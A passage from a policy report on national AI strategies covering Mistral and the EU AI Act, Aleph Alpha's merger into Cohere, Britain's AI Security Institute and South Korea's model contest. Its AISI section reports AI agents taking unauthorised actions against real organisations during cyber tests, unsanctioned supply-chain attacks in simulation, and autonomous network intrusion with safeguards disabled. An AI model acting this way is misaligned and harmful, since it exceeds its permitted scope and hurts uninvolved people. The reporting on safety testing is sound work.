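The timing gives the inference some support. In May 2022, when France chaired the Council and O was in his last days as minister, French officials proposed duties for general-purpose AI. Eighteen months later, France opposed any binding duties. Mistral was founded in between, but so much else happened in that period, most importantly the release of ChatGPT, that the timing alone doesn't show Mistral caused the change.

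French ministers also said openly that they wanted to protect European developers, and a government that wants a national champion needs little persuading to argue for rules that suit that company. Mistral's existence probably mattered more than its lobbying, because it gave ministers a company to point to when they argued that Europe still had something to lose.

Others pushed in the same direction. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, which lobbied in Berlin. Italy had no comparable company but signed the joint paper anyway, which weakens any account that centres on Mistral. American developers had been lobbying for longer and with far more money. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all tried to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials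 in 2023, 84 of them with industry.

Mistral and the three governments also won only part of what they wanted. They did not get self-regulation, and the tiers that Mensch opposed became law. The lighter duties on smaller models can't be credited to the joint paper, because the tiers were under discussion before it. The exemption for open-weight models is the part of the outcome that best suits Mistral's business, but Meta and much of the open-source software community wanted it too. On this evidence, Mistral helped bring France into the dispute and so nearly left the EU without rules for general-purpose models, but it had only a modest effect on the final wording.

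### The campaign for delay

Mistral returned to the subject on 3 July 2025, when Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking the Commission to postpone the Act's main remaining obligations for high-risk uses and general-purpose models by two years. The Commission refused the next day. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned, and Mistral had by then agreed to sign the accompanying code of practice.

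The companies got more of what they wanted on the rules for high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone those rules, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Duties for AI in areas such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. These delays of 16 and 12 months were shorter than the two years the companies had asked for.

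Mistral's role in the postponement is even harder to isolate than its role in 2023. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the Act were late, which gave even its supporters a reason to wait. Several governments wanted a pause, and France and Germany jointly called for one in November 2025. The Trump administration was attacking European technology rules at the same time. The postponement also helps Mistral less directly than it helps banks and manufacturers that use AI, although it may make them more willing to buy. Mensch told the French inquiry that Europe's regulation was still heavier than its competitors', but he seemed at least as worried about Europe's fragmented market and slow demand.

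Mistral now has more at stake in the rules it failed to stop. Large 4 would exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Other developers have used that much text. Mistral's 3,800 chips could do the computation in about a month at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026, two months before Large 4 came out.

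## Germany: Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha is a German AI company that politicians and newspapers once treated as the country's answer to OpenAI. It trained its own general-purpose language models until 2024, then moved mainly to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI models, including those made by other developers. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge into Cohere, a much larger Canadian developer. Germany's federal government had praised the company for years but held no shares in it.

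Jonas Andrulis, who had managed AI research at Apple, and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. By mid-2021 the company had raised about €28 million from venture capital firms. Its Luminous models, released in 2022, worked in five European languages, and the largest had about 70 billion parameters. Customers could run Luminous on their own servers, and Aleph Alpha later added a function that showed which parts of a text had led to an answer. Both features appealed to public bodies. The city of Heidelberg used Luminous for a chatbot that answered residents' questions, and the state of Baden-Württemberg tried it in F13, a writing aid for officials.

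After ChatGPT appeared, ministers wanted a German developer they could cite as an example. On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million, then one of the largest for any European AI company. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, joined Andrulis at the announcement in Berlin and argued that Europe needed its own AI companies as well as good AI rules. That month Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act.

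### What the $500 million consisted of

The German business press later reported that only about €110 million of the money was equity, meaning payment for shares in the company. The rest was a research grant and promises to buy Aleph Alpha's products. The table's figure for the promised orders is $500 million, converted at the exchange rate of the time, minus the equity and the grant.

| Part of the round | Approximate size | Who provided it | What it could pay for |
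| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equity | €110 million | Schwarz Group, Bosch's venture capital arm, SAP and several others | Anything, including chips and salaries |
| Research grant | €300 million | The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a charity | Research |
| Promised orders | €60 million | Investors that were also customers | The cost of serving those customers, with any profit left over |

Schwarz Group owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, and the foundation is named after the man who built up the group. So most of the $500 million came from one retail fortune in Heilbronn, an hour's drive from Heidelberg. The investors did not publish how they divided the equity. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts all the venture funding Aleph Alpha ever raised at about $126 million. That is slightly less than the sums above imply, but it supports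 the conclusion that no more than about a quarter of the headline figure was equity.

This mattered because a developer pays for chips and staff months before it knows whether a large model will be any good, so it needs money it can afford to lose, such as equity. A charity's grant has to serve research in the public interest, so a company can't freely spend it on a commercial product. Promised orders bring in cash only once there is something to deliver, and adapting software for a supermarket chain leaves fewer engineers for the next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so Aleph Alpha's new equity would have covered roughly one such attempt.

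### The turn in 2024

Luminous was already behind its competitors when Aleph Alpha received the funding. On HELM, Stanford University's comparison of language models, the largest Luminous model beat the original GPT-3 from 2020 but ranked below Abu Dhabi's Falcon-40B. It also ranked well below Mistral's first model, which had a tenth as many parameters as Luminous. The tests were in English, so they may have understated the abilities of a model built partly for German. Still, a German company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could by then download Mistral's or Meta's for free.

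Aleph Alpha's revenue was tiny. It took in less than €1 million in 2023, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026).

In August 2024 the company launched PhariaAI, which it described as an operating system for generative AI. Customers use it to adapt models, connect them to their own documents and check their answers, and the models can come from other developers. Andrulis explained the shift to Bloomberg the following month, saying that the world had changed and that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business to justify the investment. He was candid, but the explanation was also fairly comfortable for a founder, since he blamed the market and said little about how good Luminous was.

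Aleph Alpha kept training some models of its own. It released a 7-billion-parameter model alongside PhariaAI, and in October 2026 it published Kolibri, a German and English model. TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) reports that Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters and uses 3.46 billion per token. Like the smaller Falcons of 2023, it has an Apache 2.0 licence. LeMagIT's *Kolibri : Aleph Alpha lance un LLM dédié aux organisations allemandes* (2026) says Kolibri is not the best open-weight reasoning model but has some advantages in German, compliance with European law and efficiency. Falcon's makers found a similar niche in Arabic. Aleph Alpha's researchers have also worked on making other models run faster and hallucinate less.

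Andrulis, the founder, lost his job as chief executive in 2025 and has since left the company. Ilhan Scheer and Reto Spörri, a former Lidl manager, replaced him as co-chief executives. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* describes Andrulis as ousted. Schwarz Group was by then a major shareholder, but it has not published the size of its stake, and it is unclear how far it drove the change.

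### The merger with Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, the same year as Aleph Alpha, sells language models called Command to businesses and governments, which can run them on their own computers. Aleph Alpha made customers much the same offer, but Cohere's revenue reached $240 million in 2025, according to Deutscher. Cohere also has an agreement with the British government.

The Canadian and German governments laid the groundwork for Cohere and Aleph Alpha's plan. On 14 February 2026, their digital ministers, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI cooperation in Munich and launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The companies announced their plan on 24 April, and Fortune (2026) placed it among several countries' efforts to offer alternatives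 to American and Chinese technology.

Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, although the companies spoke of joining forces. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported the deal as a purchase at an undisclosed price, and Cohere's finance chief told them that "we are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere". An investment newsletter, *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, describes a share swap and cites a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that Cohere's shareholders would own about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent.

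At the reported valuation of $20 billion, 10 per cent would be worth $2 billion on paper. The newsletter suggests that the split matches the two companies' revenues. If so, Aleph Alpha would have to be taking in about $27 million a year, at least 25 times its 2023 revenue. More likely, Cohere was also paying for other things. Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* of 3 July, which also draws on Handelsblatt, says Cohere may have been attracted by Schwarz Group's promised investment and the chance of winning the German state as an anchor customer, one that places large, steady orders a supplier can rely on.

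Schwarz Group has committed €500 million. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), published by its technology arm, Schwarz Digits, describes this as "structured financing", a term that often covers loans, staged payments or shares with special conditions. Given the 2023 round, it may not all be ordinary equity. Schwarz will also supply Cohere with computing power through its cloud business, StackIT. CFi.CN reports that Schwarz is building a German data centre for up to 100,000 AI chips, far more than Mistral used to train Large 4. As with HUMAIN and the start-ups it backs, some of Schwarz's money may return to it as payment for computing.

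Negotiations took longer than some of those involved had hoped. In July the parties were still discussing how many of Aleph Alpha's employees Cohere would take on, who would lead the combined company, and what protective rights the German government would get. In late August the cabinet invited Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, to speak about AI and the economy at its retreat. Unternehmen-Heute quoted him on 26 August as saying the deal was very close.

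Aleph Alpha and Cohere signed their merger agreement on 16 September, but regulators still had to approve it. The merged company will use Cohere's name, Heidelberg will become a research centre, and Scheer will be chief operating officer.

### What each government paid and got

In April, the plan was for a company with its headquarters in Canada and, as Hemmadi (2026) reported, Canadian owners. By September, the plan was for headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Cohere (2026) also promised to invest in both countries and to provide "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Germany therefore seems to have gained from the summer's negotiations.

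Canada is paying for its influence over Cohere. The Canadian government has agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in a funding round led by Schwarz Group, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value*. Cohere completed the first part of the round on 29 October and could raise C$7 billion (about $5 billion) in total. If it raises the full amount, it will be worth about $25.5 billion and Canada's share will be roughly 4.5 per cent. Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and will invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030, slightly more than the government's maximum investment. Nvidia and Prosperity7, Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm, were already shareholders.

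*Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026), citing the news agency dpa, reports that Germany's digital ministry confirmed on 26 November that the federal government would take a symbolic stake with extensive special rights. Germany is paying one euro for it. In return, Cohere commits to making Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. The ministry calls these terms "concrete governance guarantees".

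The arrangement resembles a golden share, but the ministry has not published the terms. Their value depends on details such as whether Germany can veto a sale of Cohere or the closure of the Heidelberg centre. A promise to secure jobs is hard to enforce if it contains no numbers. The government is also considering a larger stake, which would at least give it a financial interest in the company. Wildberger has said the merger will create "a global AI champion".

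### Why Aleph Alpha gave up the race

German commentators most readily blame a shortage of money, and this explains a good deal. Aleph Alpha built Luminous with less than €30 million of equity, far less than its American competitors had. But in November 2023 it received €110 million of equity, about as much as Mistral had raised in its first round that June. Mistral needed only three months to produce a small model better than Luminous, and the final training run of Falcon-180B probably cost less than $30 million. Aleph Alpha's new equity was therefore enough for at least one respectable model.

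Aleph Alpha did not have enough money to build a series of models. Mistral's research budget for 2026 alone is €1 billion. Mistral could raise more because its early models had impressed investors and programmers, and it brought in another €385 million in December 2023. Aleph Alpha lacked money partly because its models were weak, and the shortage also contributed to their weakness.

The German state bought very little from Aleph Alpha. All of the company's customers together brought in less than €1 million in 2023, so public bodies cannot have contributed more than that. German public purchasing is also split among the federal government, sixteen states and thousands of local authorities, so a minister who favors a company cannot easily get it a large order.

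The comparison with France weakens this explanation, however. By the time the French army signed its framework agreement with Mistral, private investors already valued the company at nearly €12 billion, so large public orders can't have caused its early success. More German orders might have kept Aleph Alpha training large models for longer, but officials would have had to use a model worse than free alternatives.

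When the federal government planned a large AI project for public administration, it turned to Mistral and the German software company SAP. The digital ministry, BMDS, expected to sign a binding framework agreement with them and France by mid-2026. The partnership is open to other European providers, which may be one reason a Berlin headquarters is useful to Cohere.

Many businesses will evidently pay a developer outside the United States and China, especially if they can run its models themselves. Andrulis's explanation that the market would not pay for a European model is therefore too broad. Mistral is aiming for €1 billion in revenue this year. Cohere, which is neither American nor Chinese, has 300 customers and says its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026.

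The evidence best fits a narrower version of Andrulis's explanation, that customers would not pay extra for a German model when they could get a better one free and run it on the same servers. Aleph Alpha's early shortage of money helped put it in that position, and a few large public contracts would have limited the damage. Demand for independence has grown since 2024, particularly after the US government's order against Anthropic's models, so Andrulis may have judged the 2024 market correctly but left it too early.

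Until 2026 the federal government supported Aleph Alpha mostly through public praise, access to ministers and its position on the AI Act. It also spent around €15 million on OpenGPT-X, a research project to build European language models, but Aleph Alpha was only one of about ten partners. The government did not provide the large equity investments, reserved computing power or guaranteed orders that might have changed the company's choices. Cohere now hopes for such orders, but the government has not said how much it will buy.

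## United Kingdom: agreements with foreign labs

The United Kingdom relies on foreign companies for its most advanced AI. It has no independent developer of large language models comparable to Mistral. The government has instead signed non-binding agreements with American and Canadian labs, and it runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests their models, often before release. It also puts some money into British start-ups and supercomputers.

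### The sale of DeepMind

Britain once had a leading AI lab of its own. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its AI team in California, to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Hassabis still runs the lab from London, so Britain has kept many of the jobs and much of the expertise, but British ministers have no more formal say over Gemini than over any other American product.

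The government could probably now block a sale like DeepMind's to Google in 2014. Since January 2022, anyone seeking more than 25 per cent of a British company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, has had to notify ministers, who can block the purchase. These powers resemble the French ones that protect Mistral.

### What the agreements contain

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published memorandums of understanding with four developers of large models.

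| Developer | Date | Most specific contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025 | Research with AISI, work on online public services, and use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models |
| Cohere | Published 16 June 2025 | Cohere's latest models and expert help for research fellows, and exchanges of good practice on AI in defence |
| OpenAI | Published 21 July 2025 | A search for uses of OpenAI's models in government, and possibly data centres and more information for AISI |
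| Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025, for 36 months | Priority access to frontier models for AISI and to scientific tools for British researchers |

None of the four agreements is legally binding. The companies do not commit to prices, exclusive rights, continued access to any model for British users, or notice before withdrawing one. The government does not commit to buying anything. It mainly offers the companies joint work with officials in departments that might later become customers.

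Google's agreement comes closest to guaranteeing access. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It does not define priority, so it is unclear how early Google must provide a model or how complete the access must be. Hassabis signed the agreement, but the legal party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Under another clause, the agreement gives Google no advantage in public purchasing.

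The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is much looser. It introduces most of its specific items with "may include" or "may also". It also uses "sovereign AI" in an unusually weak sense, to mean that the UK keeps doing critical AI research and takes an active part in developing the technology, both of which it could do even if it lost access to every frontier model.

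The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has led to at least one project. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. According to Anthropic, the assistant will begin by helping people find work and training. The government was already making some use of OpenAI's models before its agreement with that company. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* mentions Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to sort public responses to policy consultations.

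The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is the only one of the four agreements with a separate section on defence. Cohere, which plans to merge with Aleph Alpha, is foreign but not American, which may matter more to the armed forces since the events of 2026.

Critics worry about lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would be too costly. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that OpenAI could hope for friendlier policy from regulators who depend on its tools, but also points out that ministers remain free to take a better offer from Anthropic. The risk comes from later contracts, and from services that officials build around one company's model and then find hard to move, rather than from the memorandums. Signing with several rival developers reduces this risk, although three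 of the four are subject to the same American export law.

DSIT has since signed similar agreements with other technology companies, including the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the network equipment maker Cisco. Both agreements were published in June 2026. AI companies also sign such agreements with other countries. The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic in April.

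### How the AI Security Institute tests models

The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of DSIT, and its annual budget was about £66 million in 2025. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

Testing begins when a lab gives AISI access to a model, ideally before release. AISI describes three kinds of test. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to quickly estimate what the model can do. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with the model. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials, ordinary users such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether the model improves their chances of success.

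The labs often give AISI access that the public doesn't get. AISI frequently tests versions of models with some safety filters switched off to find out what they could do if misused. Under the 2025 agreement, Google DeepMind also shares data and ideas with AISI and writes joint reports with it, according to IT Pro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*.

AISI tells the developer its findings, and the developer decides how to respond. The best-known success is OpenAI's GPT-5. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. That is good evidence that early access can make a product safer. AISI does not publish all its results, so it is harder to judge how often this happens. It also never certifies a model as safe,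 so a company cannot properly advertise a test as official approval.

A lab that refuses to take part faces no penalty. The 2024 Seoul safety commitments, from a summit the UK co-hosted, are also voluntary. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, praised AISI's technical ability but called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model does harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). As of August, the government had not announced any compulsory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

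### The Zero Energy evaluation

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from cyber ranges it had built, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency.

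The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

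A real attack would be harder. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which users of the public versions would have to get round. The network had no security team watching it, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is too large to dismiss, and $50 is very little for an attacker to spend. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

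Testing models this way is risky. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test in which the models had access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and that in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it a week later.

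For its next such study, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. AISI used a language model to simulate the entire scenario, so that nothing could reach the real internet. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

### Two interruptions in 2026

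British users lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, along with everyone else. The company's 16-month-old memorandum with the UK did not protect them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the American directive, whose wording was broad enough to cover AISI's British staff. They had tested Anthropic's previous hacking model two months earlier. British cyber defenders also waited longer for Mythos 5 than American ones did.

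In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, which it had never done before (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

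The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of securing American systems before partners saw the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior US official also gave a simpler reason, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI and Anthropic had launched on 22 September.

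The United States reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) presented this as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change and confirmed it on 12 October. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

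AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so its access to OpenAI's models has resumed. The Zero Energy results included no Anthropic model, but AISI expects to test other labs' models on the range later, so the omission does not show that Anthropic is still withholding access.

In June the US government issued an order under its legal powers, which no British agreement could have overridden. In September it only made a request, and Anthropic appears to have complied. A binding contract with AISI might have made complying harder, but the arrangement was voluntary, and Anthropic had little reason to dispute the request so soon after the US government had taken two of the company's models offline.

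### Start-ups, supercomputers and Stargate UK

The domestic part of British policy has grown but is still small compared with what AI developers spend. In 2025, following its AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government created a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million in funding. That is a little over half of what Mistral plans to spend on research in 2026, so the unit cannot pay for a frontier lab.

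The unit has made smaller investments instead. One of the first was £8 million for OpenBind, a project that collects data on how drugs attach to proteins. In April 2026 it also joined the $1.1 billion first funding round of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Private investors supplied most of the money. Ineffable is probably the nearest thing Britain has to a new national champion, but it has not yet shown that its approach, building systems that learn from their own experience, works better than the established one.

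The government also owns computing power. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised that Isambard-AI would be among Europe's most powerful supercomputers built for AI. It opened in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, these could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most powerful models, in just under eight weeks. A British team could therefore train a large model on Isambard-AI if the government gave the team the whole computer for two months. But many research groups share the machine, and its chips are a generation behind the newest. The government also plans a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. It cancelled an earlier version in 2024 and revived the project a year later.

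Stargate UK was supposed to add far more computing capacity. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced it in September 2025, with up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI would run its models on them for British customers whose data had to stay in the country. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing energy costs and the regulatory environment. The government had no contract that could force OpenAI to continue.

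The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, another memorandum of understanding, was signed during President Trump's state visit that same September and has also been fragile. In the text published by the White House, the two governments express a common desire to cooperate on science and technology. On 11 December 2025, DSIT (2025) credited the deal with helping to secure more than £24 billion of private investment in British technology in November alone. That figure counted commitments, which companies can postpone, as OpenAI later did. Within a week of DSIT's statement, the US suspended work on the deal because of trade disagreements, including over food standards and Britain's tax on large technology companies.

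### What Britain gains and risks

The arrangement is cheap. Mistral's research budget is about thirteen times AISI's, and Mistral's models still trail the frontier. Through AISI, British ministers learn early, and from their own staff, what the strongest models can do. Officials can also use those models for defence. Narayan said in October that two pilots with frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems. A weaker British model might have missed many of them.

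AISI's work also gives the government some standing abroad. After its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from it (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance beyond human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. According to AISI, current safety methods have "significant limitations" and nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). It is unclear whether AISI's expertise will lead to an international agreement.

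The main objection is dependence, which extends to hardware. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through software that assigns work to the machines. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that servers in Britain could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. A House of Commons committee reached a similar conclusion in July. Saran's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) argues that the government should fix start-up funding and build more of the technology at home.

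More computing capacity in Britain would help hospitals and ministries, which could run open-weight models on it whatever the US government decided. It would help AISI much less, because its testers need the newest closed models, which only the companies that make them can provide. A British champion would not solve this problem either, unless its own models reached the frontier.

Britain therefore has to give the labs reasons to cooperate. AISI offers them skilled testing and some credibility, which probably explains why they took part for years without being legally required to. These incentives may weaken as the American government does more testing of its own. Google, Microsoft and xAI have already agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States.

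The power to compel access, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wants, would strengthen Britain's position against a reluctant company. It might also have helped in September, when Anthropic would have had to weigh an informal American request against British law. It would not have helped in June, because a lab facing an American export order would have to break one country's law or leave the British market, and most would leave.

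The Oxford researchers suggest that, in the longer term, Britain could develop frontier AI in a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. They would model it on the physics laboratory CERN and on Airbus, one of the European champions that succeeded. Pooling money would address the problem that £500 million is too little. But the consortium would probably still need American chips, and several of its proposed members are already funding their own champions.

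## South Korea: a competition with eliminations

South Korea picks its AI champions through a contest. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national AI foundation model (general-purpose model) project. Teams of companies compete for state-supplied chips, and the ministry eliminates some teams after each round. The government gave several developers resources that it could take back, whereas Germany's federal government praised Aleph Alpha but placed few orders with it. By October 2026 the South Korean government had concluded that this support was too small to produce a frontier model, and it announced a second, much larger project in which the state would buy shares.

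### Five teams and a moving target

The ministry started with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI (an offshoot of a games company) and the start-up Upstage. The companies own their models. The state contributes processors (GPUs) and training data, and after each evaluation it concentrates them on the remaining teams. The target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

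Those models kept improving, so a team could make a lot of progress and still fall further behind. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, thinks the project was originally meant to build what then counted as a frontier model. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," he says in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

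Each team had only about 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 1,000 B200s would take a little over four months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Mistral's 3,800 chips would take about a month. A team could therefore train a respectable model, but it had little time for a second attempt before the next evaluation.

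### What counts as built from scratch

The first evaluation, in January 2026, turned into an argument about foreign components. The teams had published their models, and outsiders compared them with Chinese ones. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, accused Upstage of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage presented its training records to show that it had trained the model from scratch, and the accuser apologized.

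Naver Cloud's case was harder because Naver agreed on the facts. Its model could handle both text and images, and it used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 for the images. The encoder converts a picture into lists of numbers that a language model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard, replaceable part and that Naver had built the core language model itself.

Almost every developer borrows something, such as neural network designs from published research or open-source code for running them. A company that borrows only these still has to do all the training, since a new network starts with random weights. Naver had also taken the encoder's weights, which Alibaba had trained. The ministry required teams, at a minimum, to reset the weights and train the model themselves. Naver Cloud was eliminated under this rule and NC AI because of its scores.

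The rule tests skill reasonably well, because a company that can train its own encoder can presumably train the next one. It is a weaker test of independence, because Naver could keep using the downloaded encoder no matter what Alibaba did, while all five teams needed American chips.

The ministry had planned to drop only one team in January. After dropping two, it changed the rules and opened a place to newcomers, which brought more criticism. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to try again. Motif Technologies, a start-up, won the place in February.

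### How the benchmark leader came last

On 18 August the ministry announced the results of the second evaluation. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through, and Motif went out after six months. Yet its model, Motif 3, had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. By the ministry's own account, Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. (Mistral's Large 4 took over that position in October. Its score of 26 probably comes from a later and harder version of the index, so the two numbers are not comparable.)

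The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for ratings by users who tried the models. It did not publish each team's scores. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports the average score in each category and the gap between the best and worst teams, and adds that a different team came first in each. The scores below are invented, but they match all the published figures.

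| Hypothetical team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25.0 | 27.4 | 14.6 | 67.0 |
| B | 22.0 | 29.0 | 19.6 | 70.6 |
| C | 22.0 | 29.0 | 18.1 | 69.1 |
| D | 21.0 | 29.8 | 18.1 | 68.9 |
| Average | 22.5 | 28.8 | 17.6 | 68.9 |
| Gap between best and worst | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Team A scored highest on benchmarks but came last overall. It beat team D by 4 points on benchmarks but scored 2.4 points lower with the experts and 3.5 lower with the users, finishing 1.9 points behind. Benchmarks officially had the largest weight, at 40 points, but the user scores, worth up to 25, differed more between teams and so had more influence on the ranking.

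Part of the reason is how the ministry converted index scores into points. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in a component worth 25. Treating the index as a percentage would produce that result, since 16 per cent of 25 is 4. On such a scale, a model needs 100 on the index for full marks. None of the four reached 50, so each would have earned less than half of the component's points.

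The ministry could have given the best of the four models full marks and scaled the others to it. LG would then have trailed Motif by about 8.5 points on this component. If teams A to D in the example had the index scores of Motif, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG, respectively, this method would move A from last place to second. Both methods are defensible, but the choice between them could have decided which company kept its chips.

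### Motif's objection

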